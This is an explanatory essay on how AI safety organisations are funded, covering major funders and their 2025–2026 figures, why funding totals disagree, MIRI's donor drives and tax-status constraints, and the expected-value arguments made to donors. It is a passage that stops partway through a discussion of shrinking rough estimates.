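# Who funds AI safety organisations, and how small ones persuade donors

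## Who pays for AI safety work, and how much?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than any now in use. The large AI companies employ their own safety researchers. Much of the remaining work happens in charities, small research institutes and university groups, which have little to sell and depend on gifts and grants. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

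AI safety organisations ask donors to accept roughly the following argument. Companies are building AI systems that do more and more of what people do, and they may before long build systems that outperform people at most tasks. Nobody has a dependable way to make such a system do what its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. A powerful system with the wrong aims, or one used by somebody who wants a biological weapon, could do catastrophic damage and in the worst case kill everyone. Work done now lowers the chance of that. Governments have begun to make a milder version of this argument. In a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) warned that without progress on alignment, powerful models could act in ways that are hard to anticipate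 or control. Coefficient Giving argued in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that transformative AI, meaning roughly AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, may arrive within a few years. Many donors also reason from expected value and conclude that even a small chance of preventing so large a loss is worth paying for.

The money buys researchers' time, computing power and office space. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025) gives the rule of thumb that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Computing costs may explain much of the gap. Other organisations train people or provide public information instead of running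 experiments. Epoch AI collects data on how fast AI is advancing. MATS, which prepares researchers for careers in the field, began as a student side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. It now takes around 100 scholars at a time, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### Who decides

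Funders differ most usefully in who makes the decision, because that settles whom an organisation has to persuade.

Some funding comes from individuals who choose where to give their own money, and the amounts vary enormously. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI and other large-scale risks. The roughly 8,000 members of Giving What We Can have promised to give away at least a tenth of their lifetime income, and McAleese guesses that together they contribute about $1 million a year to AI safety. Giving What We Can is part of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where evidence and reasoning suggest a dollar does most good. This approach can lead the same donor to support very different causes. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, fund malaria prevention and vitamin A supplements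 as well as AI safety research. Forbes India's *Change agents* attributes their giving in both areas to their interest in the movement's ideas.

At institutional funders, staff or appointed evaluators allocate other people's money. Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, 119 of whom work on grants across all its causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which part-time recommenders (twelve in 2026) evaluate the applicants. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for rich clients and moves most of its money by recommending grants to these clients, who make the final decision.

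Individual and institutional money are hard to separate, because institutions such as Coefficient Giving and SFF depend on a few wealthy people. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. By its own account, just over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, so the couple supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. SFF ran for years on the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but in 2026 it added Moskovitz as a second funder for its main round. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of grantmakers by a platform that itself hosts grants, reports that Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of the round and Moskovitz $29.0 million. An applicant turned down by one evaluator can still try another, but a sharp fall in Moskovitz's wealth would affect both institutions. Austin Chen,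 who founded Manifund, raises that possibility in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), where he suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on the AI boom.

Companies mostly pay for safety work by employing people. McAleese multiplied guesses at team size, salary and overheads to estimate that four of them (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller Conjecture) spent $32 million a year on it, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Those teams were small by present standards, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Companies also support outside research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. It planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, much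 of it outside AI safety, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

Governments fund their own institutes and university research more readily than they fund small charities. In October 2026 Britain promised an additional £120 million ($161 million) to its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, puts the whole AI security package at more than £415 million, most of it for biosecurity and cyber defence. The institute also runs a grant fund, the Alignment Project, with over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries. Some of that money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and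 Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds among the other backers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the military research agency DARPA jointly run *AI Forge*, a programme for research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), control and robustness. Its current call offers US universities about $1.5 million each for one year. An earlier NSF programme had $20 million for 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy.

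### The terms on which money arrives

Money with conditions attached is worth less to the recipient than the same amount without them. General support lets the organisation decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI $6.9 million in general support in April 2023, which Epoch could spend on salaries, servers or rent. A restricted grant pays only for a stated purpose, so it cannot cover an unrelated project that runs short. In 2025, for example, the Packard Foundation gave the Safe AI Forum a twelve-month grant of $300,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries.

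Restrictions on grants matter when an organisation works out its runway, the time it can keep going on its reserves at its current net spending. Take a charity with $1.2 million in the bank that spends $150,000 a month and takes in $50,000. It loses $100,000 a month, so its runway is a year. If half the reserve is a grant restricted to next year's conference, the runway for everything else is six months.

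Some donors hold money back in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives them a tax deduction at once and lets them recommend grants later. Somebody who sells company shares in a good year might put $1 million into such an account, claim the deduction that year, and spread the grants over the next ten years. Tuna and Moskovitz keep part of their charitable money in these accounts, on top of roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures. This makes giving harder to count, because the money has left the donor but has not yet reached anyone who does the work.

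### From $9 million to more than $1 billion

McAleese's overview collects early estimates of AI safety spending, made at the time. The Centre for Effective Altruism put all spending at about $9 million in 2017, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours put effective altruists' spending at about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020. McAleese's own figures for 2023 total about $80 million from three funders: $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker for individuals and new projects.

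Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its giving seems to have grown faster than its leadership foresaw. In March 2026 its chief executive had cautioned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might choose to spend their time helping to create organisations that would absorb money later.

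The $9 million and $1 billion figures are not directly comparable, so their ratio does not measure growth. The first is an estimate of what the whole field spent in a year. The second is one funder's forecast of what it will promise, and some of what it promises in 2026 will pay salaries in 2028. The increase is still large after any plausible correction for these differences.

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, which gives the broadest current view of the funders. An asterisk marks a figure that the bulletin's compiler guessed, extrapolated or inferred. The other figures come from published grant lists or from the funders themselves.

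| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly with Tuna and Moskovitz's money | $409M | $1B | 2025: two public grant lists added together; 2026: its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M* | Guess from statements about grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M | 2025: a staff member's post; 2026: a target no longer on its website |
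| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 2026: its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of donors in several countries | no figure | $100M | Its own plan, in a job advertisement |
| SFF | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several funders, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
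| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M* | $40M | 2025: guess; 2026: private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M* | 2025: announcement; 2026: guess |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | $0 | $11M* | Extrapolation from grants up to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | $10M* | Guess from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
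| Manifund | Platform where donors fund public proposals | $6M | $8M* | 2025: its own data; 2026: extrapolation |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M* | 2025: public database; 2026: what its predecessor had left |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so the field would depend less on one funder if the plans came true. That is very uncertain, because the 2026 column consists mostly of intentions and includes about $300 million in guesses, $250 million of which is for the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November.

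Public attention to AI had not yet brought in many wealthy new donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted in July 2026 that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

### Why the counts disagree

Any two totals for AI safety funding will probably differ, sometimes by a factor of two. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is a good example of why, because the funder's own number and the outside estimate are both public.

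Manifund's bulletin draws on two grant lists from Coefficient Giving's website. In 2025, the fund for navigating transformative AI listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks listed 43 worth $85.0 million. The total is $409.3 million, which an earlier edition of the bulletin rounded to $400 million. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million, about $58 million less.

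Part of the explanation is scope. Global catastrophic risks include engineered pandemics as well as AI, so the second list very likely contains grants that Coefficient Giving would not count as AI safety, which pushes the outside estimate too high. But $351 million is more than the total of the first list, even though the funder's description of what it counted (technical safety, security and fieldbuilding) sounds narrower than all work on transformative AI. Either some of the fieldbuilding money is in the second list, or the lists leave grants out, or both. These errors run in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the $58 million gap doesn't show the size of either. A third figure for the same year, the $157 million in the chief executive's letter, covers only the technical safety team.

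The public lists are incomplete for 2026. By mid-October they showed $286.9 million for the year in the two funds combined, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. One missing grant is worth $160 million. Totals for past years also change, so a figure copied one month may not match the list the next. In the second half of September, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risks fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, presumably because staff had changed the date or category of some grants.

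Longview is a simpler example of the problem with scope. The figure for its 2025 giving is over $50 million in its own review of the year, over $60 million in a staff member's post, and over $75 million in a job advertisement from August 2026. The $75 million figure covers all of Longview's giving, including nuclear weapons policy, and the $50 million figure may have been published before the year ended. The estimates for 2026 are even less certain. Longview's published lifetime total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and in July the bulletin's compiler doubled that increase to estimate about $354 million for the year. The estimate in the November edition is $200 million.

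Definitions matter even more outside philanthropy. McAleese counts only research on risks from advanced AI and leaves out work on fairness, privacy or jobs. Even so, his estimates of universities' contribution range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on which academics are included, and his best guess is about $1 million. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) reports the same difficulty with governments, companies and traditional foundations. They all fund work relevant to AI safety, but it is hard to tell how relevant.

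Timing also causes discrepancies. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. If the whole grant is counted when it was made, it adds $11 million to 2021 and nothing to the next four years; if it is spread over its term, it adds $2.2 million to each year. Funders follow different conventions, as Skoglund and Jona point out, so a sum across funders mixes the two. Grantees' announcements can also lead to double counting. The research organisation FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters. That sum should not be added to the table, which already includes at least some of it.

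The same mistake can happen between funders, because some of them fund each other. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy in 2022, so McAleese subtracted those grants before adding the two funders' totals. The traceable overlaps in the 2026 column are small. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons. Even if all the money BlueDot passes on came from Coefficient Giving, these three overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1% of the column.

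Manifund has since tried to replace such sums with *Trace*, a single database of individual grants. On 1 November 2026 it held $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. It is the fullest record available, but it is rough. Software assigns most of the labels for which cause a grant served, and the compilers enter a best guess where a funder does not report its giving. For example, they put the Tactical Opportunities Fund's lifetime giving at $47 million but can itemise only 9% of it. The database's total was $2.8 billion when they announced it in August, and the totals don't show how much of the increase is new giving and how much is old grants newly entered.

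None of this changes the main finding about 2025. If Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million replaces the bulletin's $409 million, its share of the listed money drops only from 72% to 69%. The figures are much weaker for people who give directly to an organisation, because the table has no row for them. McAleese could say only that individual donors probably give at least $1 million a year. A few hundred such donors can fund the whole budget of a charity with a handful of staff.

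## How did the first AI safety organisation find its donors?

MIRI is the oldest AI safety organisation and has relied on individual donors for longer than any other. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until January 2013. It received tax-exempt status in April 2001 and began to take donations, at first only from individuals. Yudkowsky has recalled that the main financial supporter had originally backed a plan to build advanced AI as fast as possible, not safety work, and that in 2001 he had to tell that supporter alignment might be a problem.

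### The drives

MIRI raised much of its money in drives, once or twice a year. It usually relied on a matching pledge, in which a large donor promises to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a limit. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched gifts up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He joined the board of advisers that February. In 2007 the institute tried a $400,000 match, and Thiel put up half of it.

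In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who later chaired the board, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations over a month, and donors gave the full amount. The combined $250,000 was about a quarter of what MIRI spent in 2011. When MIRI announced the total, it told supporters that it depended entirely on individual donors.

That summer about twenty regular supporters put up another $125,000 in matching funds. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky had started in 2009, a reader asked what the backers would do with the money if nobody matched it, since they would presumably give it anyway. One backer replied with a non-binding plan for $1,100. If the drive reached only 80% of its goal, the backer would give 80% of the $1,100 and spend the rest on a party.

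The Singularity Institute set out to raise $100,000 at the end of 2011. It had raised only a fifth of that when Louie Helm appealed to the forum in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). One reader emptied an "altruism chip jar" and gave $1,850. Another thought it a bad sign that the institute had named no immediate use for new money in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Staff replied that the interviewee had represented the institute's positions badly. A third reader pointed out that the list of plans began with a conference that already paid for itself, so extra donations would not affect it, and then drafted a better appeal without being asked.

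Three fundraising drives in about twelve months did not raise the annual total. Gifts fell from $756,000 in 2010 to $664,000 in 2011, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the charity's tax filings. The comparison is rough because winter drives span two tax years, but the offers to match donations may mostly have changed when regular supporters gave.

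Thiel's match in the winter of 2013 was aimed at people who had not yet given much. He would add one dollar to each dollar donated, or three if it came from a "new large donor", which MIRI (2013) defined as somebody who had given it less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. A newcomer who gave $4,900 therefore brought in another $4,900 from Thiel, while one who gave $5,000 brought in $15,000. The director, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters that the drive had finished three weeks early.

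### Why small gifts mattered in law

An American charity that relies on a few rich donors can lose its status as a public charity. To keep that status, it normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and a gift from any one donor counts as public only up to 2% of total support. The Internal Revenue Service measures this over the current year and the four before it. Grants from governments and from other publicly supported charities generally count in full. A charity that falls below a third but reaches 10% can still qualify if it shows it actively seeks public money. One that fails both tests two years in a row becomes a private foundation, with stricter rules and lower limits on its donors' tax deductions.

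Suppose a charity receives $1 million over the five years, $800,000 of it from one person. The cap is 2% of $1 million, so that person's gift counts as $20,000. The other $200,000 comes in small gifts, each below the cap, and counts in full. Public support is then $220,000, or 22%, which is above the floor of 10% but short of a third. To reach a third and keep the full $800,000, the charity would need about $365,000 in small gifts. Each dollar in small gifts therefore lets it accept roughly two dollars from its large donor without falling below a third.

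In an appeal reposted on LessWrong in 2011, MIRI told supporters that it was running short of public support and that small donations mattered. The rule also gave Thiel's triple match a second use, because the match could attract new donors whose smaller gifts, such as $5,000, counted in full. MIRI received about $5 million in gifts from 2010 to 2014, so the cap for that period was around $100,000 per donor. Less than half of Thiel's own $250,000 for the 2013 fundraising year would have counted.

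### How readers became donors

Most of MIRI's larger donors had read Yudkowsky's free online writing before they gave. For MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 that year how they had first come across the institute. About 35 people answered. Twenty-one named Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, his previous blogging venue. Another four had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that he serialised online. Nearly all gave partly because they thought the mission highly important, and about half mentioned the recent turn to technical research.

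MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent a long time with effective altruism, LessWrong or the argument about AI risk, so it usually sent new contacts to those communities first rather than pressing them for money straight away. Yudkowsky had come to a similar view after spending years on other schemes before LessWrong "started actually working". During the 2012 winter drive, which had a $115,000 match from eight supporters (Singularity Institute, 2012), he wrote that he knew of no good way to scale up the institute's funding without rationalists, the community that had formed around the forum.

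However, the survey counts people, so it is a poorer guide to where the money came from. In the same discussion, a staff member named Thiel, Evans and Richard Schwall among the supporters who came through an interest in the singularity (roughly, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence) rather than through rationality. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists all three among the dozen or so donors who have given at least $500,000. Although most donors seem to have come through LessWrong, several of the largest came from an older futurist scene.

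The institute had built up that scene through the Singularity Summit, a public conference it ran from 2006 to 2012. More than 900 people came in 2011, and Thiel spoke. Fees, chiefly for Summit tickets, made up between 17% and 30% of the institute's revenue in its last three years as host, though some supporters bought a ticket instead of donating. In December 2012 the institute sold the conference to Singularity University and set aside most of the proceeds for a research team. Its fee income fell from $295,000 in 2012 to about $1,200 in 2013.

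Personal acquaintance also helped bring in donations. Staff knew their biggest Canadian supporters well enough to tell each of them to give directly and not through a Canadian affiliate. When a Hungarian donor's bank card failed in the 2012 drive, a staff member traced the fault by email to the donor's side. Donors also drew on their contacts when deciding whether to give. *Another take with more links*, a post by someone who had just given MIRI $10,000, explains that the decision rested partly on private information and shares some of it so that others can decide better.

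### What the donors wrote

The 2012 drive is unusually well documented because donors announced their gifts on LessWrong, often with a reason. One programmer, who had planned to be mostly unemployed until companies began asking to buy software he was giving away, gave $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier in the year. Another donor was giving $1,000 a month and meant to cut retirement savings the next year to give more. Somebody who had moved to a lower-paid job gave $250, and somebody else gave $20. One donor had hoped to overtake Tallinn on the public list of top donors, to show that a middle-class person could do better than the rich, but Tallinn's lead kept growing.

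These donors regarded the cause as partly theirs, and some made real financial sacrifices for it. In the summer drive of 2011, one supporter gave $5,100, the entire balance of a bank account. Such commitment is valuable to a small charity, but it also makes the charity's income depend on a narrow group whose jobs and savings may all change at once.

MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) is the fullest account of how one such donor decided. Discussions on LessWrong first convinced the anonymous donor that AI was a more pressing problem than earlier concerns. The donor then came to trust MIRI after reading a critique of it that GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published in 2012. Several of his objections seemed plainly wrong to the donor, and MIRI's staff had rejected them for much the same reasons. The donor knew that this could be bias, having first learned about the subject from Yudkowsky,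 and spent four months checking. The donor gave only when the deadline of MIRI's summer match "finally forced my hand".

MIRI selected and published this story, so we can't tell from it how common such donors were. Months of reading and argument persuaded the donor to give, and the match only determined when, though fundraisers easily confuse the two.

### From matches to targets

In 2015 MIRI stopped offering matched donations in its summer drive. The large donors who would normally have put up matching money gave directly to the drive instead. Soares (2015), the new director, set out five fundraising targets and explained what the institute would do at each. With $250,000 it could add one to three researchers and keep twelve months of runway. With $6 million it could start a second research team with a different approach to alignment.

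The MIRI drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any of its earlier drives, and passed the second target of $500,000 but not the third of $1.5 million. The average gift was about $2,400, but the typical gift was probably much smaller, since a few large ones pull up the average. This suggests that MIRI did not need a matching gift to get its supporters to give. It isn't a clean test, though, because public interest in AI risk had grown quickly that year, helped by Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute.

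The next year's drive did slightly worse, raising $589,248 from 251 donors. It fell $160,000 short of its target, and MIRI made up the difference with gifts in November and December.

### The cryptocurrency gifts

MIRI's supporters included programmers and investors who had bought or built cryptocurrencies early, and the charity benefited when prices rose. Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple payment system, gave it $525,000 in Ripple's currency, XRP, during the 2013 fundraising year. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for $227,000, well above what that portion was worth when McCaleb gave it. Prices could fall just as fast, and MIRI reported a loss of $129,000 on asset sales in its 2014 tax filing. Those sales probably included some of the remaining XRP.

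MIRI's 2017 drive raised much more, bringing in over $2.5 million from more than 300 donors. About 30% of that was a single gift of Ether worth $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Before the drive ended, MIRI (2017) announced that it had passed its last target and used up a $300,000 matching offer. The next two drives raised $951,817 from 348 donors in 2018 and $601,120 from about 259 in 2019.

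MIRI gave several reasons for the 2019 decline, which Timelines Wiki summarises. Cryptocurrency prices had dropped and there were fewer matching offers. Some donors were combining two years' gifts into one year for tax reasons. Others had left well-paid jobs they had taken in order to give, and now worked on AI safety themselves. The institute had also stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, so donors had less to judge it by. It also seemed to need money less, because Open Philanthropy had begun to make it large grants. Nobody measured how much each of these contributed to the decline.

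MIRI held no formal fundraising drive in 2020. In May 2021 it received two gifts far larger than any individual had given it before. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million in MKR, the token of the lending system MakerDAO, on condition that MIRI spend no more than $2.5 million of it a year. Buterin gave another $4.4 million in Ether. Together they came to about three times what MIRI spent in 2021.

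They were also the kind of gift that the public-support test discounts most. MIRI's gifts and investment income from 2020 to 2024 totalled about $38.5 million, so under the ordinary calculation only about $770,000 of the anonymous $15.6 million would count as public support. However, the IRS lets charities exclude some unusually large and unexpected gifts from the calculation.

The reserve let MIRI go without formal fundraising drives until 2025, and other giving shrank in the meantime. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, reports $596,000 in gifts, half the 2023 figure and less than in 2010.

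### Who paid, in the end?

The tax filings give annual totals from 2010 on. The column for gifts includes grants from institutions.

| Year | Revenue | Gifts and grants | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91M | $0.76M | $0.64M |
| 2011 | $0.95M | $0.66M | $0.96M |
| 2012 | $1.63M | $1.01M | $1.31M |
| 2013 | $1.72M | $1.33M | $0.70M |
| 2014 | $1.13M | $1.24M | $0.95M |
| 2015 | $1.66M | $1.58M | $1.65M |
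| 2016 | $2.36M | $2.28M | $1.76M |
| 2017 | $5.94M | $5.85M | $2.12M |
| 2018 | $5.71M | $5.52M | $3.66M |
| 2019 | $4.76M | $4.55M | $6.05M |
| 2020 | $7.84M | $7.63M | $7.72M |
| 2021 | $25.56M | $25.77M | $6.81M |

Gifts exceed revenue in 2014 and 2021 because MIRI lost money on asset sales in those years. The early and late years are also not quite comparable. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) mentions a recent switch to accrual accounting, which records income when a donor commits it rather than when the cash arrives.

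The best breakdown by donor covers March 2013 to February 2014, when MIRI raised about $1.66 million. McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn gave $875,000 of that, or 53%. All other individuals gave $690,000, or 42%, including matching donations from their employers. Most of the rest was an in-kind donation. MIRI received no grants, although it had begun to apply for some.

Only a rough breakdown by type of donor is possible for 2010 to 2021, when gifts and grants totalled $58.2 million. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives totals up to July 2022 of $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $900,000 from SFF and $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another charity, granted $900,000 in 2019 and 2020. Institutions therefore supplied about $17 million, or 30% of the total. Individual gifts of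 known size from Buterin, McCaleb, Thiel, Tallinn and the anonymous MKR donor come to $21.6 million, or 37%.

Small donors gave at most the remaining third, about $19 million. Their true share must be much lower, because that third also includes gifts from at least four other people who have each given $500,000 or more, and further gifts of undisclosed size from Thiel and Tallinn. The percentages also depend heavily on one year. If the count stops at the end of 2020, the institutions' share rises from 30% to about half.

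## What argument is put to donors, and does it hold?

A gift to an AI safety organisation does more good than the same gift elsewhere only if four things are true. Advanced AI must pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. Work done now must be able to reduce that risk. The work must have few other funders, because otherwise the best of it will happen anyway. The organisation asking for money must use additional donations to reduce the risk.

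Donors can accept the first three and still have no reason to support the organisation asking for money. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder whose critique helped bring one donor to MIRI, held roughly that position at first. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he accepted that AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not consider MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

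### What a billion dollars would have to do

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and that $1 billion of safety work would cut that chance by one part in a hundred, to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that fall of 0.1 percentage points averts 8 million deaths in expectation, at $125 per death averted. If the same $1 billion cuts the risk by only one part in ten thousand, it averts 80,000 deaths, at $12,500 each.

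GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, estimates that the money GiveWell directed between 2022 and 2024 saved lives at an average cost of $3,500 each through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 through mosquito nets. AI safety is about thirty to forty times as cost-effective as these programmes on the first assumption and two to four times less cost-effective on the second. It matches the vaccination programme if $1 billion cuts the risk by about one part in 3,600.

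The table gives the cost of averting one death for other combinations.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | $1 billion cuts it by 1 part in 100 | by 1 part in 1,000 | by 1 part in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 50% | $25 | $250 | $2,500 |

The two inputs are multiplied, so a tenfold error in either changes the result tenfold. But the size of the reduction is much less certain than the risk. People can at least argue about the risk using evidence from the progress of AI and the behaviour of existing models. Measuring the reduction would require comparing a world that spent the billion with one that didn't, and a world with a 10% risk looks just like one with a 9.9% risk until something goes wrong. The reduction could be a hundred times smaller than the table's lowest figure, or even negative if the research mainly helped companies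 build dangerous systems sooner.

GiveWell's figures are estimates too. GiveWell (2017) warns that they have many limitations, so its staff also weigh an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence. But GiveWell can draw on many good studies of what happens to children who receive the medicine or the nets, and no comparable studies of efforts to prevent extinction exist.

The answer also depends on how much donors value future people, since the calculation counts only people alive today. Adding ten future people for every living one lowers the cost from $12,500 to about $1,140, and a donor who expects humanity to last for millions of years can make it as small as they like. Counting future people increases the estimated loss from extinction, but it isn't evidence that the money prevents extinction.

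The third premise weakens as the field raises more money. For example, if each doubling of total spending bought the same reduction in risk, a dollar added to $1 billion would buy a hundredth of what a dollar added to $10 million would. An estimate from the years when the whole field spent only a few million dollars is therefore a poor guide to what a gift would achieve in 2026, even if it was right at the time.

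### What the next dollar buys

A donor gives to one organisation, so an average for a billion dollars of mixed work is only a starting point. The donor also needs an explanation of how the money would reduce risk. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post from the Singularity Institute's time, tried to provide one in terms of how many AI researchers a dollar could persuade to take safety seriously. It argued that blog posts had already persuaded the easiest, while the hardest would need years of friendship with somebody who cared about the subject. Many in between would respond to good papers by many different authors in the journals they read, but those papers did not yet exist. This argument specifies what the money would fund, and a donor could check later whether the papers appeared. It does not establish how much safer the world becomes for each researcher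 who is persuaded.

Money given to the Singularity Institute might not have paid for work on AI. When Karnofsky (2011) asked its staff to list everything they were doing, the first item was a planned panel of experts who would make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as diet and nutrition.

Jaan Tallinn, already one of the institute's largest donors, also found the fourth premise hard to judge. In an exchange published by GiveWell, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if its behaviour departed from what its makers expected. Tallinn wanted more research of this kind, but conceded that its exact value was hard to assess because nobody knew when the systems that would need it would be built. Karnofsky answered that this uncertainty was exactly his problem. They drew opposite conclusions from it, which suggests that the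 facts they had did not settle whether to give.

### Eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a talk at its 2009 Summit called "How much it matters to know what matters". According to The New Atlantis, whose correspondent was unimpressed, she argued that people tend to act out roles instead of pursuing goals, as when they spend four years at medical school without first comparing salaries, and that a little calculation would help them achieve far more. She then estimated that $100 of funding for work on AI risk would save about 800 lives, and that half a day of a person's time would do the same.

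Eight lives per dollar is a thousand times better than the $125 case above. If Salamon counted only the roughly 6.8 billion people alive in 2009, the estimate requires each million dollars to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points. At that rate, $85 million would remove a 10% risk completely. The field has since spent several times that sum, and hardly anyone in it believes the risk has gone. So if the estimate ever held, it held only for the first few million dollars. That is possible, since the first people to work on a neglected problem may achieve far more than the thousandth. But the conclusion then depends on assuming that the first dollars were extraordinarily productive, which nobody could test.

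Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it relied on many simplifications and guesses. The number later circulated without the warning. LessWrong readers argued over it in the comments on the summer appeal of the Singularity Institute (2011). One checked the transcript and replied that a rough calculation with a result like that was probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, said he would give his money to the institute if the claim was true, and planned to look into it. A third thought that believing sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions was a bad general strategy, and wanted to know why this argument was different from all the others of the same form.

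The figure got people's attention, but it also made some of them more suspicious, which is reasonable. At 12 cents per life, people start to question the person making the claim rather than the programme, which is what they would question at $3,000.

### How far to shrink a rough estimate

Karnofsky turned this suspicion into a general argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He started with restaurant reviews, where most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over an average of 5 from three. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88.

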